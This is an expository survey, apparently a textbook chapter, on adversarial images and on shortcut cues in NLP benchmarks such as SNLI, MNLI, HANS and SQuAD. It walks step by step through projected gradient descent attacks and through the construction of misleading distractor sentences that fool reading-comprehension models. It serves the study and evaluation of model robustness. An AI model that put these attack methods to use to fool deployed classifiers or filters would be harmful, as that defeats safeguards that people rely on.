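Showing GPT-5 the original image alongside the altered one improved its accuracy, but it still answered most questions incorrectly. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), it scored 26.7% on counting questions with both images, 11.6 points more than with the altered image alone. On medical images, it scored 39.9%, a gain of 8.4 points. GPT-5 could in principle have found the changes by comparing the two images, so its errors are hard to attribute to a lack of visual information.

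## Adversarial images

To make an adversarial image, a computer searches for a tiny change to the original that makes a particular classifier err. Unlike a swapped background or an added leg, this change can be invisible to a person. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made leading image networks mislabel photographs by altering them imperceptibly. Almost every network trained in the ordinary way has since shown the same weakness.

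### How an attack works

A digital photograph is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that give the red, green and blue levels of each pixel. An attacker may move each number up or down by at most ε, the budget. Accuracy under attack is a model's accuracy when each photograph gets the permitted change that is worst for that model:

accuracy under attack = share of test photographs x for which f(x + δ) = y for every permitted change δ

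Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and δ is a list of changes, one for each number. A photograph counts as an error if there is even one harmful δ. Researchers usually set ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files normally store each colour level as a whole number from 0 to 255, so these limits allow each level to change by up to eight or four steps.

Nobody can try every permitted change. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, but with just three options for each (up, down or unchanged) there are already 3^3072 combinations. Researchers instead search with the gradient, which gives the effect of a small increase in each number on the model's error. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual method, projected gradient descent:

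1. Start with a random change within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, a measure of how badly the model's output fits the correct label.
3. Move each number a small step in whichever direction increases the loss.
4. Pull any number that has gone past the budget back to the limit, and repeat from step 2.

Training also follows a gradient, but it adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas an attack adjusts the picture to increase it.

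The search can miss a harmful change, so measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by accuracy under attack. One network's accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 92% to 58% under a simple search and to 52% under two stronger ones. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and also records any other attack's results if it finds more errors. It generally excludes defences that add randomness to the model, because these often make the gradient harder to follow without making the model much more robust.

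### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in a photograph by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cow" and a negative total means "camel". A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 numbers. Suppose also that the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. The attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight by 1/255 and raises every number that has a negative weight by the same amount, so that each change reduces the score:

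change in score = 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a photograph to which the classifier assigns a 95% probability of showing a cow has a score of about 2.9. The attack lowers this to about −3.0, a probability of 5%, without changing any colour level by more than one step.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each input number moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than under attack. Such noise would almost never change the classifier's label, so high accuracy on randomly corrupted images is weak evidence of accuracy under attack.

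Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014. They argued that although real networks are not linear, these networks behave almost linearly over such short distances.

A network may also be fragile because it has too few parameters, regardless of what it has learned about cows. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure a classifier's stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They prove, under assumptions that include some unavoidable error in the labels or the model, that a classifier which fits n training examples with only about n parameters must be unstable. Fitting the examples closely with high stability requires on the order of n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. For a million photographs of the size above, that would be roughly 150 billion parameters,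 or far fewer if photographs vary along only a small number of dimensions.

### Missing concepts or invisible patterns

On one reading, adversarial errors show that a model never had the concept. Changing the colour levels in a photo of a cow by 1/255 does not make it a photo of a camel, so a classifier that changes its answer must have been responding to something other than the cow.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the model is responding to patterns that really predict the label but that people do not see. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With labels y of +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture.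 A feature that is useful but not robust helps the model classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter pictures so that the feature misleads the model.

Such features can make a classifier highly accurate on ordinary images and almost always wrong on altered ones. Suppose a faint pattern averages +0.3 in cats and −0.3 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. This pattern alone identifies the animal 62% of the time. The sum of a hundred independent patterns of this strength is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each pattern by 0.6 can lower the cat average to −0.3 and raise the dog average to +0.3, which makes the same sum wrong 99.9% of the time.

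To find out whether real networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels:

1. They took an ordinary training picture, such as a dog, and chose a different target label, such as "cat".
2. They made a small adversarial change, so that an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat.
3. They labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
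4. They trained a new network on a whole set of such pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

They chose the target label at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, under which all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "bird". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test pictures. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
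|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial pictures, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy with random labels might partly come from faint visible changes towards the target class. Gabriel Goh tested for this and found that they could account for a small amount of it. The fixed rule is a stronger control because a network that learned from the visible animals would label every normal dog "cat" and every normal cat "bird", and would score zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned patterns from the adversarial changes that also occur in normal pictures.

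In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the invisible patterns by rebuilding the training pictures to keep only the features used by a network that was already robust. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

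The patterns also help explain why an adversarial image made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often.

These experiments show that some adversarial changes contain information about the label, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial images built by Preetum Nakkiran from which a network can't learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Such an error fits neither reading well, because the model is not using a predictive pattern, but its mistake may be specific to one training run.

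### Artefacts or real features

The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the invisible patterns could come from the animals or from how people collected and processed the photographs. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that predictive success alone cannot show whether such patterns are real features, which scientists could usefully study, or artefacts of how deep networks process data.

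An artefact can still be informative. A lens flare is a product of the camera, but it is good evidence that a bright light was near the frame. Someone who knows how flares arise can use them as evidence and knows when they will mislead. Nobody knows this much about most of the patterns that networks use, so it is premature either to dismiss them as noise or to conclude that the network has detected something about cats that people have missed.

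*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small parts of what people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which predict the label well but are easy to disturb. A network that relied on whiskers would be responding to the cat, though in a fragile way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), however, argues that if the invisible patterns were as useful as natural features, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. It concludes that the patterns are not useful in that way.

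Testing on new sources of data would help separate these possibilities. A pattern left by one collection's image compression should stop predicting the label in pictures from elsewhere, whereas whiskers should still predict "cat". Either way, relying on a fragile pattern is a shortcut if the intended rule would withstand the attack.

### How people respond to adversarial images

Adversarial changes affect people to some extent, which makes it harder to argue that the patterns have nothing to do with recognising objects. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that networks had misclassified, including some that looked like abstract designs or television static, and asked them to guess the machine's label. People usually chose that label over the alternatives. This suggests that the networks' answers were not arbitrary, but guessing a label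 from a short list is much easier than seeing the object. A person might choose "school bus" over "flute" for a pattern of yellow and black stripes without thinking it looked like a bus.

Other experiments tested whether adversarial changes alter people's judgements. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Elsayed's group found in 2018 that changes designed to fool ordinary networks could also fool people, but only when people had little time to look. In a 2023 experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people questions such as which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. People picked the picture altered towards the named category somewhat more often than chance. Gaziv's group found in the same year that small changes had more effect on people when they were computed against a robust network, and more time to look does not always help people judge such pictures correctly.

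Human vision is therefore somewhat sensitive to the same patterns, although the effect on ordinary networks is far larger. The comparison also puts the networks at a disadvantage, because each attack uses the network's own gradient and nobody can calculate a gradient for a person. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that individual people might have weak spots of their own that remain hidden because researchers can't search for them directly.

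### How robust current classifiers are

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures at every step and teach the network to label the attacked versions correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a typical ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual. The table gives the highest accuracies under attack that RobustBench lists.

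| Test set | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The list also includes networks without adversarial training. One scores 94.78% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another scores 76.52% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but both score 0.00% under attack. A rule that always outputs "cat" would do better than the first network under attack, because it gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right however the pictures are altered. Accuracy under attack therefore also means little unless ordinary accuracy is high.

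These records all date from 2024 or earlier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no newer model in RobustBench as of July 2026, so the list cannot show whether more recent designs would do better. It also found that 30 robust ImageNet models had lower accuracy on unaltered images, by 8.5 points on average, than the published figures for normally trained networks of the same design. This would be expected if adversarial training removes patterns that help with ordinary images, though the training methods may also have differed in other ways.

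Attacks continue to lower some scores. Bunzel lists one CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record. RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, the lowest accuracy that any attack is known to have produced on that model.

Larger networks and datasets alone seem unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Reaching that level would require about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 advanced AI chips roughly 3,000 years.

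### When a permitted change alters the picture

Part of the remaining error comes from the benchmarks rather than the model. The budget is meant to ensure that an attack preserves the image's meaning, but it only limits the size of the change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes the requirement explicit by defining a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. Benchmarks can't easily check this, so they assume it for every change within the budget.

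Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether attacked pictures could still be labelled correctly, using the 2,629 of 10,000 that their best CIFAR-10 model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and the model GPT-4 labelled those pictures. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a different animal where the original had shown a horse.

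If the people would also have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%. Without the invalid pictures, it would be about 96%, and the network's accuracy would rise from 73.7% to 79.5%. These estimates are rough because only three people took part, all from the team. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, so a small change can hide much of an animal. The 90% figure does not measure how accurate people would be on pictures altered to fool them, because the search targeted the network.

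*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same problem with another robust model. Attacks within 8/255 that fooled the model fairly often changed what people saw in a similar way. This is a stronger objection than saying that people can see the changes, because they can notice odd speckles on a horse and still see a horse. People often notice changes of 8/255, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025).

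A perfect score on the standard benchmark is therefore the wrong target, because a model would have to label a picture "horse" even after the attack had made it look like something else. That would be excessive invariance. In a better benchmark, people would check the attacked pictures and remove those whose labels no longer fit.

### Robust models still disagree with people

A classifier can be highly accurate under attack and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they used an image generator to search for pictures that one labelled, say, "lion" and the other "race car". Ten people then chose between the two labels for each of the 1,008 resulting pictures.

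The four classifiers each matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to target them, while a person's answer matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the picture about 86% of the time. The two classifiers targeted by a picture always disagreed, and exactly one of them could match a given answer, so the classifiers' scores had to average 50%. But they did not all have to be so close to 50%. A classifier that categorized the pictures as people do would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower.

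The better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used in the search. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often. These results do not contradict the RobustBench scores, because the generated pictures were not small alterations of photographs. Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable for pictures close to its training pictures, but it does not determine how the model classifies pictures that differ more from them.

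### What a worst-case failure says about a capacity

Small random changes to an input almost never change the answer of the linear classifier described earlier, but small changes chosen by an attacker can change it completely. Whether the classifier has a capacity therefore depends on which changes the claim covers. An adversarial error refutes the claim that a model recognises cows after every change too small for a person to see, but it does little to weaken the claim that the model recognises cows in ordinary photographs. Accuracy on new photographs is better evidence for that claim.

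The failure is also poor evidence about which cue a normally trained model uses. A network that identifies cows by the animal and one that identifies them by the grass could both score close to zero under attack, so a low score barely helps to distinguish them. Testing the model on a picture of a cow on sand would be far more informative.

One could object that a network that identifies cows by the animal itself also lacks the concept, because anyone who had it would be unaffected by invisible changes to a picture. The network's failure is hard to excuse as a lapse in performance rather than competence, since the attacked picture still shows the cow and requires no unrelated skill. The failure does show that the network's rule differs from a person's. Whether the network therefore lacks the concept depends on whether having the concept requires stability under every tiny change. If it does,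 no classifier on RobustBench has the concept, and people may not have it either, since some small changes affect them.

Accuracy under attack also counts a picture as a failure whether one small change would make the classifier mislabel it or millions would. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) estimates how common these harmful changes are, and finds that many improvements on robustness benchmarks come from eliminating them around pictures that had few to begin with. Conversely, training on more varied pictures can make harmful changes rarer without raising accuracy under attack. For a claim about ordinary use, the frequency of harmful changes matters more than whether one exists.

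A classifier's worst-case performance matters most when someone has a reason to look for images that fool it. A person trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter needs only one change that works, so the filter's accuracy on ordinary pictures offers little protection. For a biologist sorting camera-trap photographs, who has no such opponent, a new location is a bigger risk than an adversarial image.

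## Cues and altered sentences in text classification

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph without a person noticing, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers who test text classifiers therefore mostly make visible edits and control how each edit affects the meaning. Many of their tests concern natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

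Two collections, SNLI and MNLI, together hold nearly a million such pairs. The premises in SNLI are photo captions, while those in MNLI come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. For both collections, paid workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

### Cues in the hypothesis alone

The workers' writing habits make it possible to guess many labels without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

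| Label | Hypothesis | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | A vague number, and no mention of men or women |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | A motive |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | "Not" |

A quick way to write a sentence that follows from a premise is to make the premise vaguer, so words like "animal" and "outdoors" are signs of entailment in SNLI. Adding a motive makes a sentence that may or may not be true, and adding "not" or "nobody" makes a false one. Even "cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the premises describe photographs of dogs. The instructions for writing the sentences may have encouraged these habits, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for two dogs in a field.

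Without the premise, a solver lacks information it needs, so even a competent one should do little better than chance. Yet a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right on 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which this classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full model they tried scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy items and 64.1% on its hard ones. They infer that such models rely heavily on the cues. But on the hard items the cues led the simple classifier to the wrong label, so a model that copied it would score zero on them. The full model must therefore have used something else as well, most likely the premise.

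The cues are hard to remove afterwards. If researchers deleted every contradiction that contained "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their model, given no premises, was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, with the largest gains on SNLI and MNLI. On one dataset converted automatically from another task, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6%.

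A classifier that succeeds without the premise may be using general knowledge rather than a shortcut. For example, one of the ten datasets includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a reader could judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, but they distinguish it from knowledge of a dataset's statistical quirks.

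*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also guess the labels when language models, rather than paid workers, wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI's, so model-written hypotheses may share cues that SNLI's lack.

### Word overlap

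A model can also read both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models were using three rules, and built a test set called HANS on which each rule fails:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the premise's words follows from it | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
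| Any unbroken run of words in the premise follows from it | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete phrase or clause in the premise follows from it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 pairs, built from templates. In half of them the hypothesis follows, so the rules give the right answer. The researchers trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "does not follow". The models were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed. When it did not, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would score 50%.

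Scores this far below chance suggest that the models were following the rules, since confusion alone would have caused errors in both directions. Paid workers also found HANS hard, getting only 76% of a sample right, but unlike the models they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%).

The training data explain much of the failure. MNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

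Despite this failure, BERT may have been able to represent word order. It had done well on other tests of matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen think BERT probably had this information, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that information for inference. When they added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS.

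That improvement could have come from memorising the templates, so they also withheld some templates from training. BERT did well on some of the withheld types. But it scored 0% on passive sentences from which the hypothesis did follow. The added pairs still included many passive sentences from which it did not follow, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating the passive as a sign that the hypothesis does not follow.

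More recent training methods reduce the problem without removing it. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT scored 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. A method that automatically searches for shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them raised this score to 54.3% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by less than one percentage point. But 54.3% is close to what guessing would give, and the score varied widely among the three training runs.

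### Distracting sentences

In reading comprehension, word overlap can lead a model to the wrong part of a text. The benchmark SQuAD consists of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a model answers by selecting words from the paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled an answer but was about something else. They made these sentences in four steps:

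1. Change key words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" refers to NBC and foreign television.
2. Choose a fake answer of the right grammatical type, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people to correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

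Jia and Liang gave a model a paragraph in which John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the model correctly named him as the quarterback who was 38 in that game. When they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

When Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each paragraph, the average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. (F1 measures how far the selected words overlap with the correct answer.) The drop is partly a worst case, because they tried up to five sentences per paragraph and kept whichever hurt each model most. When they chose one sentence at random, the models averaged about 47% and people's scores fell from 92.6% to 89.2%, so the added sentence misled models far more than it misled people.

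Adding the sentence is a meaning-preserving change, since the original answer is still correct and in the paragraph. But these models treated a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV as if it were about Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang call this overstability, a form of the excessive invariance described earlier. It differs from the error image networks make under attack, which is to overreact to a tiny change.

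### Contrast sets

Researchers can test overstability more directly by making a small edit that changes the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make such edits to items from ten datasets. In one dataset, a model judges whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The statement that school uniforms emphasise social divisions opposes the claim "Uniforms should be worn at school", but supports it if an editor changes "worn" to "banned".

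A contrast set consists of an original item and its edited versions. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. Unlike output consistency, it does not increase just because a model repeats an answer.

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
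| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

In the IMDb data, each review is paired with an edited version that has the opposite label. The model mislabeled 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Since the two error rates add up to 22.0%, almost no pair can have contained two errors. The model's failures were therefore almost always cases of failing to switch its answer after the edit.

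The most striking result came from a grammatical parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase describes "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. It seems to have tended to link the phrase to the same word, whatever came after "with".

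The edits did not make the task much harder for people. Members of the research team who had not written the items scored 94.3% on original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. Their largest drop across the four datasets they tried was 6.8 points.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a wrong rule but cannot confirm a right one, because nobody can write every possible edit. A pass can still be good evidence, though not proof. The experts kept each edit small so that most of the original cues would stay in place, and a model that relied on those cues would tend to give the same answer to both versions and fail.

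### CheckList

Contrast sets need experts to write and label each new item. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, offer a method that takes less work, modelled on software testing, with three kinds of test. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a particular way, or at least not the opposite way. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences, often built from a template, that target one skill. The first two kinds often need no correct labels, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change, so they can run on any collection of text, such as messages to airlines on Twitter.

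Ribeiro and colleagues tested five systems that label text as positive, negative or neutral: commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The products date from November 2019.

| Kind of test | Example | Expected result | Failure rates, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a request for flights | Same label | 6.4% to 20.8% |
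| Invariance | Swap two neighbouring letters | Same label | 3.8% to 10.4% |
| Directional | Add "You are lame." | Not more positive | 0.0% to 34.6% |
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 7.2% to 100% |

A system that labelled everything "negative" would be perfectly stable, like the rule that always outputs "cow". It would pass the first three rows and fail only the last.

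A high failure rate can also result from how a test is set up. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." But its training data had only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted its answer as neutral only if it gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. The failure would matter to a company that wanted to use the system, but it is weak evidence that BERT could not tell a neutral sentence from an opinion, because its training never required a neutral answer.

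### Removing the nouns

The edits described so far leave enough information for a correct answer. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead took that information out by removing all the nouns from NLI items. The hypothesis about the bamboo seller would become "A is not taking for any of her." A person could hardly judge whether that sentence contradicted a premise, although it still contains the word "not".

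They compared MNLI with ANLI. The writers of the ANLI benchmark tried to fool strong models with their hypotheses, so models could rely less on simple cues. The table gives the retained share, R.

| Model | MNLI without nouns | ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
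| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept more on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Very different kinds of models followed the same pattern, so a difference between the benchmarks probably caused it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49% is corrected for its favourite answer. As mentioned earlier, its raw accuracy gives only 22%.

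Grok 4.7 is the exception, as it kept nearly as much of its accuracy on altered items in ANLI as in MNLI. Its accuracy on the unaltered items was higher on ANLI (77.9%) than on MNLI (71.8%). Reasoning may have helped it reconstruct what was missing, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because they tested only one reasoning model, on 400 items per task. They also had to use raw accuracy, since Grok returns no scores for its answers. If it favoured one answer, as DeepSeek did, correcting for this could change both of its figures.

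### Cues or memory

The models may have scored highly on MNLI without nouns because they used cues that remained, or because they had memorised the items. MNLI is old and widely copied, so their training data could plausibly have included it.

If memorization explained the models' performance, they should do better on texts they had seen in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of part of the OLMo models' training data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found matches for 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 71% from its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. The models had thus probably seen more of ANLI's source texts, yet they retained less of their performance on ANLI.

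The researchers also compared items whose premises their search had found with the remaining items, across four models and several kinds of alteration. Only seven of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, when about four would be expected to by chance, and the differences went in both directions. The search could not detect reworded copies of the items, and it found too few hypotheses for a similar comparison.

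The cue explanation fit the MNLI results better, but only for some models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated Gururangan's division into easy and hard items. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. When they instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", its score fell more on the easy items. The other OLMo model and Qwen showed the same reversal. The models that ran on companies' servers did not, and GPT-4o's score fell 9.2 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones when the nouns were removed.

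### Items that no model had seen

To test for memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not in the study wrote the hypotheses for most items, using either MNLI's instructions and examples or instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the labels agreed. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid the cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

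No model could have memorised these items. If memory had caused the robustness on MNLI, it should have disappeared. Instead, it depended on the style:

| New items | R without nouns (eight models) | R with only nouns and verbs (seven models) |
|---|---|---|
| In MNLI's style | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the usual cues | 37–57% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested showed the opposite. The reversal is the stronger evidence, because if the MNLI-style items were just easier, they should have kept their advantage under both changes. Grok also followed the pattern, keeping 50% on the MNLI-style items without nouns and 42% on the others, so its reasoning had not made it insensitive to the cues.

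The set has weaknesses. Most items had only one volunteer's label, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues were longer. The effect also varied in size. DeepSeek kept 53% in one style and 49% in the other, a small difference for so few items.

If a model keeps its score after information is removed from the inputs, the benchmark can be passed without that information. This makes MNLI a weaker test of inference, but it isn't evidence that the models can't infer. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the complete items without the usual cues, which is direct evidence that they can judge what follows from a sentence, at least for pairs clear enough that the volunteer and the writer agreed.

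Besides using cues, a model can answer with information missing by drawing on prior knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark in which each question comes with passages of evidence. Without those passages, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier could not guess the answers from the wording of the questions, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge. A high retained share is therefore evidence against BioASQ as a test of reading, although the models' knowledge is real.

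### Whether other datasets reveal known shortcuts

Researchers often skip such edits and instead test a model on a second dataset for the same task. But a shortcut may work on the second dataset too, as the earlier discussion of misspecified benchmarks showed. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this for question answering, where earlier work had identified several shortcuts. One is to pick an answer near words from the question. Another is to pick the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "Who".

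Researchers ranked ten models trained on SQuAD in two ways. The first ranking used accuracy on another dataset. The second used the drop in accuracy from SQuAD test questions that a shortcut could solve to those that it could not. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Test set | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) |
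|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were thus worse guides to shortcut reliance than the ordinary test. T5-Large scored best on NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% when a shortcut was unavailable, compared with 3.6% for the model that relied least on shortcuts. The exact values of τ are uncertain because there were only ten models and the differences between them are small, but the gap between the best and worst test sets is wide.

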